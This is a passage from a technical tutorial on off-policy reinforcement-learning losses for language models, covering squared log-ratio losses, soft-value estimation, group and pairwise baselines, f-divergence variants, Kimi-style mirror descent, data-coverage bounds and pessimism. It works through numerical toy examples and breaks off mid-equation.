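Researchers used squared violations of an optimality condition well before they trained language models this way. Cao and colleagues trace the approach to path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies on the fact that advantages add up along a trajectory. For any stretch of a trajectory from state s_i to a later state s_j, with fixed results and no discounting,

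V*(s_i) = Σ ( r − β log( π*/π_ref ) ) + V*(s_j),

where the sum runs over the steps in between. The original work regularised with entropy, which amounts to a uniform reference policy. The equality holds along any sequence of actions, including those the optimal policy would rarely take, so one can penalise violations of it on old trajectories.

A second line of work began with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object such as a molecule step by step and aims to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Different sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule, so the method also uses a backward policy, π_B, that assigns probabilities to the ways an object could have come about. Trajectory balance, which Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from the equality

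Z π_F(τ) = R(x) π_B(τ|x),

where π_F is the policy that builds the object, τ is the sequence of steps, x is the finished object, R is its reward and Z is a learned constant. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. A text has only one sequence of tokens that produces it, so π_B is 1. Setting R to π_ref exp(r/β) then turns the equality into π_F = π*, and trajectory balance becomes the squared log-ratio loss, up to a factor of β².

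Z may also be unknown. Work on approximate inference by Richter, Nüsken and colleagues in 2020 and 2021 removed Z by minimising a variance. If the model equals π*, the quantity r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the same for every response, so its variance over any dataset is zero. Cao and colleagues show that, up to a factor of 2β, the gradient of this variance matches the update in their class that has ω = 1 and uses the quantity's average over the data as the baseline. They also prove that minimising this variance gives the same optimal policies as trajectory Bellman residual minimisation, a 2025 method for language-model reasoning that fits a value function instead of a policy.

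The squared error has also been used in large-scale training. According to Fawkes and Hartford, the developers of the models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 used a version whose reference policy is the copy of the model that generated the data. So, as in advantage-weighted regression, the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point.

### Other losses with the same property

The argument for data independence used only the fact that a square has its minimum at zero. Fawkes and Hartford show that other functions of Δ work as well, and that each one corresponds to a different measure of distance between policies. They start from the f-divergences,

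D_f(π_θ ‖ π*) = E_π*[ f( π_θ(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Both directions of the KL divergence belong to this family. For each f, they define a loss for a single response,

L_f(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ ( f′(exp(t)) − f′(1) ) dt.

When f is strictly convex, the slope of this loss is zero only at Δ = 0, so the loss on each response is lowest where the model equals the target. Any data distribution that covers π* therefore gives the same optimum. When the responses come from the model itself and we treat them as fixed when differentiating, the loss's average gradient equals the gradient of D_f. Conversely, every strictly convex, differentiable loss on Δ with its minimum at zero corresponds to some f-divergence.

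The table lists four members of the family, all from a subfamily indexed by the parameter α. The last two columns show the loss for a response that the model produces a hundred times too rarely or a hundred times too often.

| Divergence | α | Loss for one response | 100 times too rare | 100 times too frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1 | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| Hellinger | 0.5 | 4 exp(−Δ/2) + 2Δ − 4 | 26.8 | 5.6 |
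| Reverse KL | 1 | ½Δ² | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Pearson χ² | 2 | exp(Δ) − Δ − 1 | 3.6 | 94.4 |

The forward KL loss has the same formula as the k3 estimator, with π* in place of π_ref. Differentiating k3 as a separate penalty led to the wrong policy because the reward was not part of k3. Minimising the forward KL loss leads to π* because the target already includes the reward. This works even on stored data, where weighted likelihood would need importance weights. A developer can therefore use the forward KL's strong penalty for neglecting good responses without sampling from π* or π_ref.

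The exponentials are a practical difficulty when β is small. With β = 0.005 and rewards between 0 and 1, they can reach exp(200). Fawkes and Hartford therefore multiply Δ by β before applying the loss. This rescaling changes the squared error only by a constant factor. It makes the other losses more like the squared error, because it moves Δ closer to zero, where all the losses have the same curvature.

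Fawkes and Hartford tested the family on four kinds of problem. On a two-dimensional grid with a high-reward region in each corner, the forward KL and Hellinger losses found all four regions and fitted the distribution faster than trajectory balance, while the Pearson loss stayed in the first region it found. In molecule design, α = 0.75 produced more varied molecules than trajectory balance, while α = 1.2 produced only a few different ones. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the most diverse high-reward molecules. Fawkes and Hartford also adapted an image model of handwritten digits to draw only even or only odd digits. Among the even digits, trajectory balance drew too many 0s and 6s, while other members of the family spread their output more uniformly. All these losses have the same optimum in theory, so the differences come from how training proceeds and from what a model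 of limited capacity can fit.

The language-model test is the most relevant to stale data. Fawkes and Hartford trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for 300 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, using responses that were 50 steps old. They used no importance weights, clipping or masking. The choice of loss again traded variety in the outputs against reward. They could not get standard GRPO to work at this delay, and an optimised version of PPO, with clipping and other safeguards, gave inconsistent results across the model families. With three runs per configuration, this is good evidence that such losses tolerate a long delay, but weaker evidence about fixed datasets, because new responses kept arriving throughout training.

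## What if the normalising constant or the advantage is unknown?

The squared log-ratio loss contains the advantage, r(x,y) − V*(x), but finding the exact soft value V* takes too much computation. A developer therefore has to estimate V* or rearrange the loss so that V* no longer appears.

### What a wrong value does

Suppose the developer uses some other number V in place of V*. The loss is then zero only if the model equals

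π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V)/β).

These target values add up to Z exp(−V/β), which is 1 only when V = V*. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so for any other V no policy can match all the targets. Some error remains, and the data determine where it adds least to the loss.

In the three-response example, using the replay buffer's mean reward of 0.6 as the value left c with a probability of only about 0.05. The target values are then 0.082, 0.008 and 0.050, which sum to 0.139, so the model has to distribute the remaining 0.861 among the responses. When it trains on the buffer, where c is the most common response, errors on c add heavily to the loss, so nearly all the surplus goes to a. With data from π_ref, the surplus goes to c instead, because c makes up only 1% of the responses and errors on it add almost nothing to the loss.

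| Value used | Sum of target values | Final probability of c, replay buffer | Final probability of c, data from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.536 | 0.446 | 0.118 |
| 0.107 (V*) | 1 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 0.6 | 0.139 | 0.052 | 0.910 |

The target's proportions are correct in every row, since c is always 35.5% of the sum. Only the total is wrong, but that makes the answer depend on ν again.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, bound the damage. Let π_V be the policy that results from a fixed value V, and let V̄ be the average of r − β log(π_V/π_ref) over the data. Then for every response,

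|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V̄ − V)(1 − π_V(y|x)/ν(y|x))|.

For the buffer and V = 0.6, the right side is 3.8, and the largest actual error, for response b, is 1.95. The second factor is zero when the data follow π_V, so a wrong baseline does no harm in on-policy training, but it does a lot of harm when training on stored data.

A single constant for all prompts is not enough either. With β = 0.25, the soft value is 0.107 for a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time and 0.831 for one it answers correctly half the time. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO, an earlier method for learning from single ratings, because it assumes one normalising constant for all prompts in a batch.

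### Learning the value together with the policy

Their own method, Direct Reward Optimisation, is for logs in which each prompt has one response and one rating, such as a thumbs-up from a user. It adds a second function V_φ(x), with its own parameters φ, and minimises

E_ν[ ( r(x,y) − V_φ(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

over both θ and φ. The pair (π*, V*) makes this loss zero. It is the only pair that does so if ν and π_ref can produce the same responses. A loss of zero forces the policy to equal π_ref exp((r − V)/β), and since its probabilities sum to one, V has to be V*. The two functions can therefore train separately, without any constraint linking them.

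For each batch, the value update moves V_φ(x) toward r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the sampled response, and the policy update is the one from the previous section with V_φ in place of V*. The policy gradient is smaller by a factor of β, so Richemond and colleagues multiply it by 1/β, which worked better in their experiments.

For a fixed policy, the best value is the average of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the data. On the replay buffer, this equals the mean reward, 0.6, at the start of training, when the log-ratios are all zero, and it falls to 0.107 as the policy approaches π*. The mean reward is therefore a reasonable value for the first step, but keeping it as training continues does harm.

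This approach also requires training a second function, V_φ. With one response per prompt, V_φ is trained on a single noisy observation of each prompt's value, so it has to generalise from similar prompts. Any remaining error in V_φ affects the policy as in the bound above.

### Subtracting the group mean

With several responses to the same prompt, no second function is necessary. Tang and colleagues define the regularised reward

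R_θ(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

If the model equals π*, R equals V*(x) for every response. In the example, a and b both have a reward of 0 and a log-ratio of −0.429, so R = 0 + 0.25 × 0.429 = 0.107. Response c has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of 3.571, so R = 1 − 0.25 × 3.571 = 0.107. AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization) relies only on R being the same for all responses, so it does not need the value of V*(x). Its off-policy loss is half the variance of R over the stored responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If ν, π_ref and the candidate policies can all produce the same responses, π* is the only minimiser.

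In the gradient of the variance, each response's coefficient is its R minus the average R. For each of n stored responses, AGRO estimates this average from the other n − 1. The next table works through one update for a group of four responses (a, b, c and c), using a model that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Stored response | Reward | β × log-ratio | R | Mean R of the other three | Coefficient |
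|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.147 | 0.147 | 0.043 | +0.104 |
| b | 0 | 0.026 | −0.026 | 0.101 | −0.127 |
| c | 1 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.066 | +0.012 |
| c | 1 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.066 | +0.012 |

The update multiplies each coefficient by ∇log π_θ and adds the results. (Tang and colleagues also multiply by β/n, which only rescales the learning rate.) With one logit per response, the logits of a, b and c change in proportion to +0.104, −0.127 and +0.023. If they change by exactly these amounts, the new probabilities are 0.527, 0.084 and 0.389, all closer to the optimal 0.586, 0.059 and 0.355. The probability of c falls although its logit rises, because the logit of a rises more.

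With the exact soft value, the coefficient of c would be −0.030 instead of +0.012. The group mean is a noisy substitute for V*, but the noise vanishes at π*, where every coefficient is zero in every group. The average must be over R, not r, because subtracting the group's mean reward of 0.5 from R would make all four coefficients negative and bring back the fixed-value problem.

Using the group mean also discards information. When 50 responses from π_ref contain no c, a model that starts at π_ref has R = 0 for all of them, so it doesn't change. With V* known, the same batch raised the probability of c. The model also stays unchanged when a group contains only c or when a prompt has a single response.

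Choosing the size of β is difficult in practice. The log-ratio of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient grows with the length T. Tang and colleagues conclude that β should shrink roughly as 1/T to keep the penalty's strength constant. If the method instead updates token by token, β can stay near 1.

### Taking differences of pairs

Subtracting the regularised rewards of two responses to the same prompt also removes V*, and the loss becomes

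( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β log( π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log( π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )².

The variance of a quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so the average of this loss over pairs equals the variance up to a constant factor. For two responses, AGRO's update has this pairwise form. Tang and colleagues note that it resembles contrastive policy gradient. Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, describe that method as an off-policy policy gradient that needs the right baseline but no importance sampling.

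The older preference methods use the same cancellation. They train on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, and they need no numerical rewards. IPO (identity preference optimisation) penalises the squared difference between 1 and β times the gap in log-ratios, so it treats every preferred response as exactly one unit of reward better than the other. This is correct for c against a in the example, because the log-ratios at π* differ by 4.0 and β is 0.25. DPO (direct preference optimisation) replaces the square with a logistic loss on the same gap. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward, which does not contain the soft value.

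REBEL, a method from 2024, regresses differences in reward on differences in log-ratio, with the previous version of the policy as the reference. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds on REBEL and explains that working with pairs avoids the need to assume a constant normalising sum, as some earlier methods did, or to train another network to approximate it, which takes extra memory and computation.

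Like groups, pairs need two responses to the same prompt. A language model can generate a second answer at any time, but an agent in the middle of a web task can't as easily try a second action. Qi and colleagues rule out DPO for WebRL because returning a web page to an earlier state is hard, so one can rarely observe the results of two different clicks on the same page.

### Estimating the value from reference samples

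The soft value can also be computed from an average over the reference policy, V*(x) = β log E_π_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)]. Before training, a developer can sample responses from π_ref, average exp(r/β), take the logarithm and multiply by β. The estimate stays valid throughout training because π_ref does not change. Once V* has been estimated, training can use even a single stored response per prompt.

As with the forward KL, the average is hard to estimate because it depends on rare responses with a large reward. With 50 draws in the example, the estimate is 0 if c does not appear (60.5% of the time), 0.182 if it appears once and 0.286 if it appears twice. Training on the replay buffer then gives c a final probability of 0.446 if it does not appear in the draws and 0.280 if it appears once, compared with the correct 0.355. The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

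Smaller values of β make this far worse. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the reward is 0 or 1, and β is 0.05. The soft value is 0.77, but a group of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no successes, which makes the estimate 0. In that case, dividing the error by β puts every target log-ratio off by 15.4, a factor of nearly five million in probability.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, tested this approach in rounds, using the latest copy of the model as the reference. They find that the estimate is good only if the number of responses per prompt is at least on the order of one divided by the success rate. When they trained models on mathematics problems with this approach, the runs were unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger β.

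### What Kimi's method approximates

Kimi K1.5 and K2 replace the soft value with the mean reward. Their method is a form of policy mirror descent, which solves a new KL-regularised problem in each round. The current model π_t generates the responses and serves as the reference, so the exact solution for that round is π_t exp(r/β)/Z_t. Training minimises the squared error with r̄, the mean reward of π_t on the prompt, in place of β log Z_t.

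The approximation is accurate when β is large. Otherwise r̄ is too low, because the soft value is never below the mean reward of the reference policy. With π_ref as π_t in the example, r̄ is 0.01 and V* is 0.107. As with any wrong value, the result depends on the data. But here the data always come from π_t, so Xu and colleagues could work out what it is:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( (r(y) − r̄)/β − W( (λ/β²) exp((r(y) − r̄)/β) ) ).

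W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w exp(w), and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is also the exact maximiser of

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/2β) χ²(π ‖ π_t).

The method therefore solves a regularised problem with a second, implicit penalty. In a blog post, Xu and colleagues contrast this with the usual reading of the method as a policy gradient with a KL penalty toward a periodically updated reference.

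The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, so it mainly penalises large jumps. In the example, its coefficient is 0.013 and the divergence of π* from π_ref is 12, so the extra penalty at π* would be 0.16, which is more than its regularised reward of 0.107. One round therefore raises the probability of c from 0.01 to 0.132 instead of 0.355. If each round fits perfectly, the next two raise it to 0.586 and 0.963, whereas exact updates would raise it to 0.968 and more than 0.999.

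Xu and colleagues show that the exact update and Kimi's can differ enormously when β is small. If a fraction p of the responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the exact update multiplies the probability of each failure by about exp(−1/β)/p, and Kimi's multiplies it by about exp(−p/β). For p = 0.2 and β = 0.05, these factors are about 10⁻⁸ and 0.02. Kimi's update is more conservative, especially when few responses succeed, and it remains so as β goes to zero.

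The mean reward is also much easier to estimate than Z_t, because a single lucky sample changes the target much less. For the problem with a 1% success rate and β = 0.05, consider a failed response in a group of 16. If the other 15 also failed, its target log-ratio is 0 whether the group is used to estimate Z_t or the mean reward. If one of them succeeded, the target is −17.3 with the estimated Z_t, but only −1.3 with the mean reward. Exact updates would make faster progress given unlimited samples, so the advantage of Kimi's method is that it tolerates small groups.

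The derivation requires the responses to come from that round's reference policy, so none of this applies to a replay buffer with a fixed reference policy. With the buffer's mean reward subtracted and departures from the original π_ref penalised, c ended at 0.052.

### The same loss as a value-fitting problem

The equivalence that Cao and colleagues prove between minimising the variance and fitting a value function is easiest to see for whole responses. Suppose a developer fits a function f(x,y) to the stored rewards by least squares, minimising E_ν[(f − r)²], and then uses the policy

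π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((f(x,y) − V_f(x))/β), with V_f(x) = β log E_π_ref[exp(f(x,y)/β)].

Solving for f gives f = V_f + β log(π_f/π_ref), so the regression error f − r equals V_f minus the regularised reward of π_f. The squared error is the Direct Reward Optimisation loss, except that the value is computed from f instead of a separate function. Adding a constant to f for a given prompt changes V_f but leaves π_f unchanged. The best constant makes V_f equal to the mean regularised reward over the data for that prompt, and the remaining loss is the variance of that reward.

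The origin of the data does not matter, because a response has the same reward whoever wrote it. A regression that covers all the responses therefore recovers the reward from any mixture of sources.

For a response generated in H steps, f assigns a number to every action in every state. The Bellman residual of a step is

f(s_h,a_h) − r_h − V_f(s_{h+1}),

the amount by which the prediction differs from the reward plus the value of the next state. Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds up the residuals along a whole response and squares the sum. Substituting f = V_f + β log(π_f/π_ref) at each step makes the values in between cancel. What remains is V_f(s_1) minus the regularised reward of the response, as in the one-step case. The equivalence requires that the class of functions f allow adding any function of the prompt to the first step's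 values.

### Random transitions

If actions have random results, the equality that defines π* holds only on average over the possible next states. Updates for whole trajectories can then reinforce an old agent's behaviour, as explained in the previous section, and the effect can be large.

Suppose a web agent's first click leads to one of two pages with equal probability. Each page has a left and a right button. The task will succeed on the lucky page and fail on the unlucky page, whichever button the agent presses. The reference policy and the optimal policy both press each button half the time. The stored data come from an old agent that pressed left 90% of the time.

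At the optimal policy, the regularised reward is 1 for every trajectory through the lucky page and 0 for every trajectory through the unlucky one. The group mean is 0.5, so each stored press has a coefficient of +0.5 on the lucky page and −0.5 on the unlucky page. Most of those presses were on the left button, so the update makes the model press left more often on the lucky page and less often on the unlucky one. With β = 0.25, minimising the variance leaves the model pressing left 71% of the time on the lucky page and 2% on the unlucky page, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

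Random rewards at the end of a single response cause no such bias. Least squares learns the average reward of each response, and there are no later actions that could be wrongly credited or blamed for chance differences in reward.

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, restores this situation for conversations, where the human user's replies are random. It takes a conversation up to some turn, generates two different responses from that point, and continues each to the end with the current policy. It then fits the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the difference between the final rewards. Both continuations share the same earlier turns, so the randomness in those turns cancels. Randomness in the later turns adds noise to the target but does not bias it, because the loss contains the log-ratios of only the two responses at the chosen turn.

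This requires restarting from a given point, which for text only means feeding the same history to the model again. It also requires new continuations in every round, because stored ones would measure how well an older policy finishes the conversation. The final rewards estimate how well a response turns out if the current policy finishes the conversation, so each round improves on that policy instead of aiming at a fixed π*.

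### Training a critic

A separate value for each page also removes the bias. In the two-button example, the lucky page has a soft value of 1 and the unlucky page 0. A press on either has an advantage of zero, so π* stays where it is. The page-by-page loss in WebRL uses such values. Since its agents cannot easily restart from a page, Qi and colleagues train a critic, a network that predicts from the instruction and the current page whether the attempt will succeed. They fit it with a cross-entropy loss to the final outcomes of stored attempts. The advantage of an action is then

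A = λ ( r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ) + (1 − λ) ( r_T − V(s_t) ),

where r_T is the final reward and λ, which has nothing to do with the constant in Kimi's method, is 0.5. (In their experiments they also discount later rewards by 0.9 per step.) The first term depends on the critic's judgement of the next page, so it inherits the critic's errors. The second uses the actual outcome, which is noisy because later mistakes and luck affect it. Suppose a click takes the agent from a page with a predicted success rate of 0.3 to one with 0.5. Ignoring the discount, the click's advantage is 0.45 if the attempt eventually succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. With the outcome alone, the failure would have given it −0.3.

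However, cross-entropy training makes this critic estimate the success rate of whichever agents produced the data, rather than V*, which includes the KL penalty and assumes optimal play afterwards. In the three-response example, it would learn 0.6 from the replay buffer and 0.01 from π_ref data, neither of which is close to the V* of 0.107.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge the substitution and argue in an appendix that it still improves the policy. Their proof compares the data policy μ with a new policy exp((Q^μ − V^μ)/β), where Q^μ includes the reference term β log π_ref and V^μ is the soft value of μ, which does count the penalty. The values of this expression sum to more than one over actions unless μ already has this form. The improvement argument works once they are normalised, but the squared error uses the unnormalised expression as its target, so its solution again depends on the data.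 The proof therefore supports improving on the data policy, but it does not show that the loss as implemented reaches π* regardless of the data. In practice, the agent performed better when the critic trained on both new attempts and the replay buffer than on new attempts alone.

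## Which restrictions on the data remain under a squared error?

In the appendix that derives the squared log-ratio loss, Qi and colleagues write that there is "no restriction on the data distribution" ν. But they add that stable improvement often needs some control over ν, because the aim is to make successful actions more likely and correct the current policy's weaknesses. WebRL therefore trains on both fresh attempts by the current model and stored successes from earlier phases.

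Wang and colleagues use the same form of loss in their web agent, MiRA, but make a weaker claim about it. MiRA splits a task into subgoals, trains a second critic to predict the agent's progress, and adds 0.3 times the predicted progress of each step to the reward. The model then fits β times its log-ratio to the resulting advantage estimate, using replayed data. Wang and colleagues state that this does not guarantee that the policy improves. This is partly because the target is not the exact advantage for any single task, so the solution depends on the data, as it does with any incorrect target. Even exact advantages would not fully guarantee improvement.

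The argument that π* is the only minimiser assumed that the data contain every response, that the model can represent π*, and that the average over the data is exact. Language-model training violates all three assumptions to some degree.

### Responses that never appear in the data

Suppose the replay buffer in the three-response example contains a and c but never b. A known soft value would still determine the probability of b, but methods that subtract a group mean don't use one. The variance loss is zero whenever a and c have the same regularised reward, which happens when the model produces a 1.65 times as often as c. A model that answers b 90% of the time, a 6.2% and c 3.8% therefore has zero loss, even though its regularised reward is −0.451, far below the reference policy's 0.010.

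Gradient descent from the reference policy does not end up there, but it still moves the probability of b in the wrong direction. The coefficients within a group sum to zero, so with one logit per response, b's logit stays fixed while c's rises and a's falls by the same amount. Training stops at probabilities of 0.426 for a, 0.315 for b and 0.259 for c. The probability of b has more than tripled, although b is worthless and has never been sampled or scored. This result does not depend on the proportions of a and c in the buffer.

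We can read the trained model as an estimate of the reward, because every policy that can produce the same responses as π_ref is optimal for some reward function, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. For this model, that function assigns 0 to a, 1 to c and 0.5 to b. The values for a and c come from the data, but the value for b comes from where training happened to start, and it is too high.

Fresh samples correct such errors. Once the model answers b three times in ten, many of its own attempts are b. These earn no reward, so the update makes b less likely. This is why WebRL's mixture of old successes and new attempts is safer than the old successes alone. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) shows that offline methods for learning from preference data, such as DPO, need data that cover all responses, whereas methods that also sample from the current policy need less coverage.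 Fresh samples used only to estimate the KL penalty don't need rewards, because the log-ratio of b already shows that the model has moved too far toward b.

Any text dataset is missing almost every possible response. How training changes the probabilities of the missing responses depends on how the model generalises. Training on one correct proof probably raises the probability of close paraphrases too, so a dataset can cover far more than the exact strings it contains, but it is hard to check in advance how much more.

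### When the model cannot match the target

If no setting of the parameters reproduces π*, some error remains, and ν determines where. Return to the agent that should click "submit" with probability 0.9 on one page and 0.1 on another but cannot tell the pages apart. If both pages are equally common, the forward KL and the reverse KL are both lowest at 0.5. The squared error has a different answer for each mix of stored clicks:

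| Share of stored clicks that are "submit", on both pages | Fitted probability of "submit" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.31 |

If the data come from an agent that submitted too often, the trained agent will submit too rarely. The squared error averages logarithms, and the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1 is log 0.3. When nearly all the stored clicks are "submit", the model's probability of submitting ends up close to 0.3, with a large error on the alternative, which the data seldom contain. So when the model is too limited, the stored actions matter as well as the stored states. If clicks are sampled from the current model instead, the update is the reverse KL gradient and the probability of submitting returns to 0.5.

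A larger model solves this only if the two pages look different to the agent. Wang and colleagues note that a website's true state includes server databases and hidden page elements that the agent never sees. Two situations that call for different clicks can therefore look the same, even when the agent has the history of earlier actions.

### Rare responses and the need to cover every policy

Even if the data source can produce every response and the model can represent π*, a finite dataset provides little information about rare responses. If the average squared error in log-probability is 0.01, a response that makes up half the data has an error of at most 0.14, so its probability is within about 15% of the target. One that makes up a ten-thousandth of the data can have an error of 10, a factor of about 22,000 in probability, so a low loss is no evidence that the model gives such responses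 the right probability.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a bound on the final policy. They consider n prompts with several stored responses each, and a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes π*. Let π̂ be the candidate with the lowest variance loss on these data. Their Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − ζ and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ (H + B) √( (1 + C) log(|Π|/ζ) / n ).

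H is the number of steps in a response, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and B is a limit on the size of β times the log-ratio of a whole response. The coverage constant C limits how far any candidate can be from the data:

Σ_h χ²(d_h^π ‖ d_h^ν) ≤ C for every π in Π,

where d_h^π is the distribution of what policy π encounters and does at step h. The condition on B excludes nothing important, since π* itself satisfies it with B = H, but an ordinary language model does not satisfy it automatically.

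The proof starts with the shortfall in regularised reward, which equals β KL(π̂ ‖ π*). This divergence is an average over responses from π̂, whereas the loss is an average over stored responses. Moving from one average to the other introduces a factor of √(1 + C). The optimal policy has zero variance on any dataset, so π̂ must also have zero variance on the sample. Its true variance is then probably small.

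The constant has to cover all candidates because nobody knows in advance which one the minimisation will select. For example, the policy that answers b 90% of the time has a perfect loss on the buffer without b, so the data must be able to rule it out, even though it is very different from π*.

| Data source | χ² divergence of π* from the data | Largest χ² divergence of any policy |
|---|---|---|
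| Replay buffer (20% a, 20% b, 60% c) | 0.94 | 4 |
| π_ref | 12.05 | 99 |
| Buffer without b | infinite | infinite |

Importance weights toward π* depend on the middle column, while the theorem depends on the last. The squared error removes importance weights from the update, but the guarantee still depends on their second moment. These values grow quickly with response length. By the final step, the state contains nearly the whole response, so C includes the divergence between distributions over whole responses. If one candidate differs from the data source by a second moment of 1.05 per token, C is at least about 17,000 for 200 tokens, and keeping the same bound takes about 17,000 times as many prompts.

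The theorem gives an upper bound, so it does not prove that training needs that much data. Language models generalise between similar responses, but the bound accounts for this only through the size of the class. The theorem also assumes that each action has a fixed result, so it applies to generating text but not to using most websites.

### A likelihood term on the data

Cao and colleagues obtain a weaker requirement by adding ordinary imitation of the stored responses. The policy now minimises

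β × (average of −log π(y|x) over the data) + √n × (variance loss).

In the gradient, this shifts the baseline. The coefficient of a stored response becomes its regularised reward R, minus the group mean of R, plus a constant δ. With n prompts and m responses per prompt, δ is (m − 1)/(2m√n), or about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each.

Arnal and colleagues introduced such a shift in 2025 as asymmetric REINFORCE, named after the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and studied it mainly without a KL penalty. Lowering the baseline puts more weight on successes and less on failures. The intuition is that a failure from another policy may be one the current model would never make, so suppressing it would help little.

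For the version with the KL penalty, Theorem 5 compares π̂ with any policy π that stays within the support of π_ref and not too far from it:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ ( Σ_h χ²(d_h^π ‖ d_h^ν) + (H + B)² log(N/ζ) ) / √n.

N measures the size of the policy class, which no longer has to be finite. Only the comparison policy's divergence appears, so the data need not cover the other candidates. Researchers call this single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage.

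When b is missing, the data do not cover π* either, because π* gives b a probability of 0.059. But the trained policy can still be compared with a policy that never answers b and otherwise keeps the proportions of π*, giving a with probability 0.622 and c with probability 0.378. This comparison policy has a regularised reward of 0.092, only 0.015 below the optimum. If the buffer contains 25% a and 75% c, the comparison policy's divergence from the data is 0.74. With enough prompts, the trained policy must therefore do nearly as well as the comparison policy or better.

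The next table shows the results of training from the reference policy with and without a shift. I set δ to 0.05, which is larger than the theorem would give for a big dataset, to make the effect visible.

| Buffer | δ | a | b | c | Regularised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a, 20% b, 60% c | 0 | 0.586 | 0.059 | 0.355 | 0.107 |
| 20% a, 20% b, 60% c | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.076 | 0.428 | 0.103 |
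| 25% a, 75% c | 0 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.029 |
| 25% a, 75% c | 0.05 | 0.546 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.089 |

With complete data, the shift makes the result worse by 0.004, because it draws the model toward the proportions in the buffer. When b is missing, the shift improves it by 0.060, because raising the likelihood of the stored responses takes probability away from b, the only other response.

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call this principle pessimism. It assumes that an action is bad if the data do not determine how good it is. Cao and colleagues show that the likelihood term applies this principle, because minimising the combined loss is equivalent to a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the stored rewards but makes the policy look as poor as possible compared with the data source, and the learner chooses the policy that does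 best against this adversary. In the example, the adversary has to leave a and c about one unit of reward apart but can make b as bad as the class of reward functions allows, so a policy that relies on b does badly.

The result has three limitations. The equivalence requires the policy class to contain the normalised geometric average of any two of its policies, and a language model of fixed size may not satisfy this. The divergence also stands outside a square root in Theorem 5, so the bound for the plain loss can be tighter when the data cover every candidate moderately well. Finally, pessimism excludes good answers that nobody has tried. The likelihood term would have removed b even if b had been an excellent answer missing from the data.

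### Pessimism through the choice of baseline

Some squared-error methods are more cautious than their derivation suggests, even without an explicit likelihood term. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, study methods whose reference policy is the older model π_old that generated the data. Their main examples are A*-PO and OAPL, which estimate the soft value by averaging exp(r/β) over a group of responses. For any fixed advantage A, the ratio ρ = π/π_old of the resulting policy satisfies

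log ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = A(y)/β,

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Its sign depends on the average of exp(A/β) over responses from π_old:

- If the average is 1, τ is zero and the policy is the usual exponential one.
- If it is above 1, τ is positive and ρ grows roughly in proportion to a large advantage, instead of exponentially.
- If it is below 1, τ is negative, ρ exceeds exp(A/β), and a small error in the advantage can change it greatly.

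Kimi uses the mean reward, which makes τ positive and produces its implicit χ² penalty. Sakhi and colleagues show that the estimator in OAPL's derivation makes τ negative whenever groups are finite and rewards vary. The exponentials of the scaled advantages average exactly 1 within each group, but the loss depends on a response's average advantage across groups, and the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. The working version of OAPL uses a much larger β to compute advantages than to penalise departures from π_old. This brings the advantages close to the reward minus the group mean and makes τ positive again. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that the second β works because it restores pessimism.

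A negative τ makes the policy aggressive only relative to the estimated advantages, which may be too small. In the three-response example with groups of four and π_ref used as π_old, a success raises the estimated value of its own group, so response c receives an average advantage of 0.33 instead of 0.893. Its final probability is 0.046, far below its probability of 0.355 under π*. The stronger argument against a negative τ is that it is sensitive to errors, particularly when β is small.

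Sakhi and colleagues propose the advantage r − r̄ + β, where r̄ is the group's mean reward, and prove that this makes τ at least 1. With the same groups of four, it raises the probability of c only to 0.029. The added β is closely related to the shift in asymmetric REINFORCE. Adding δ to every advantage and expanding the square gives

(β log ρ − A − δ)² = (β log ρ − A)² − 2βδ log π + constant,

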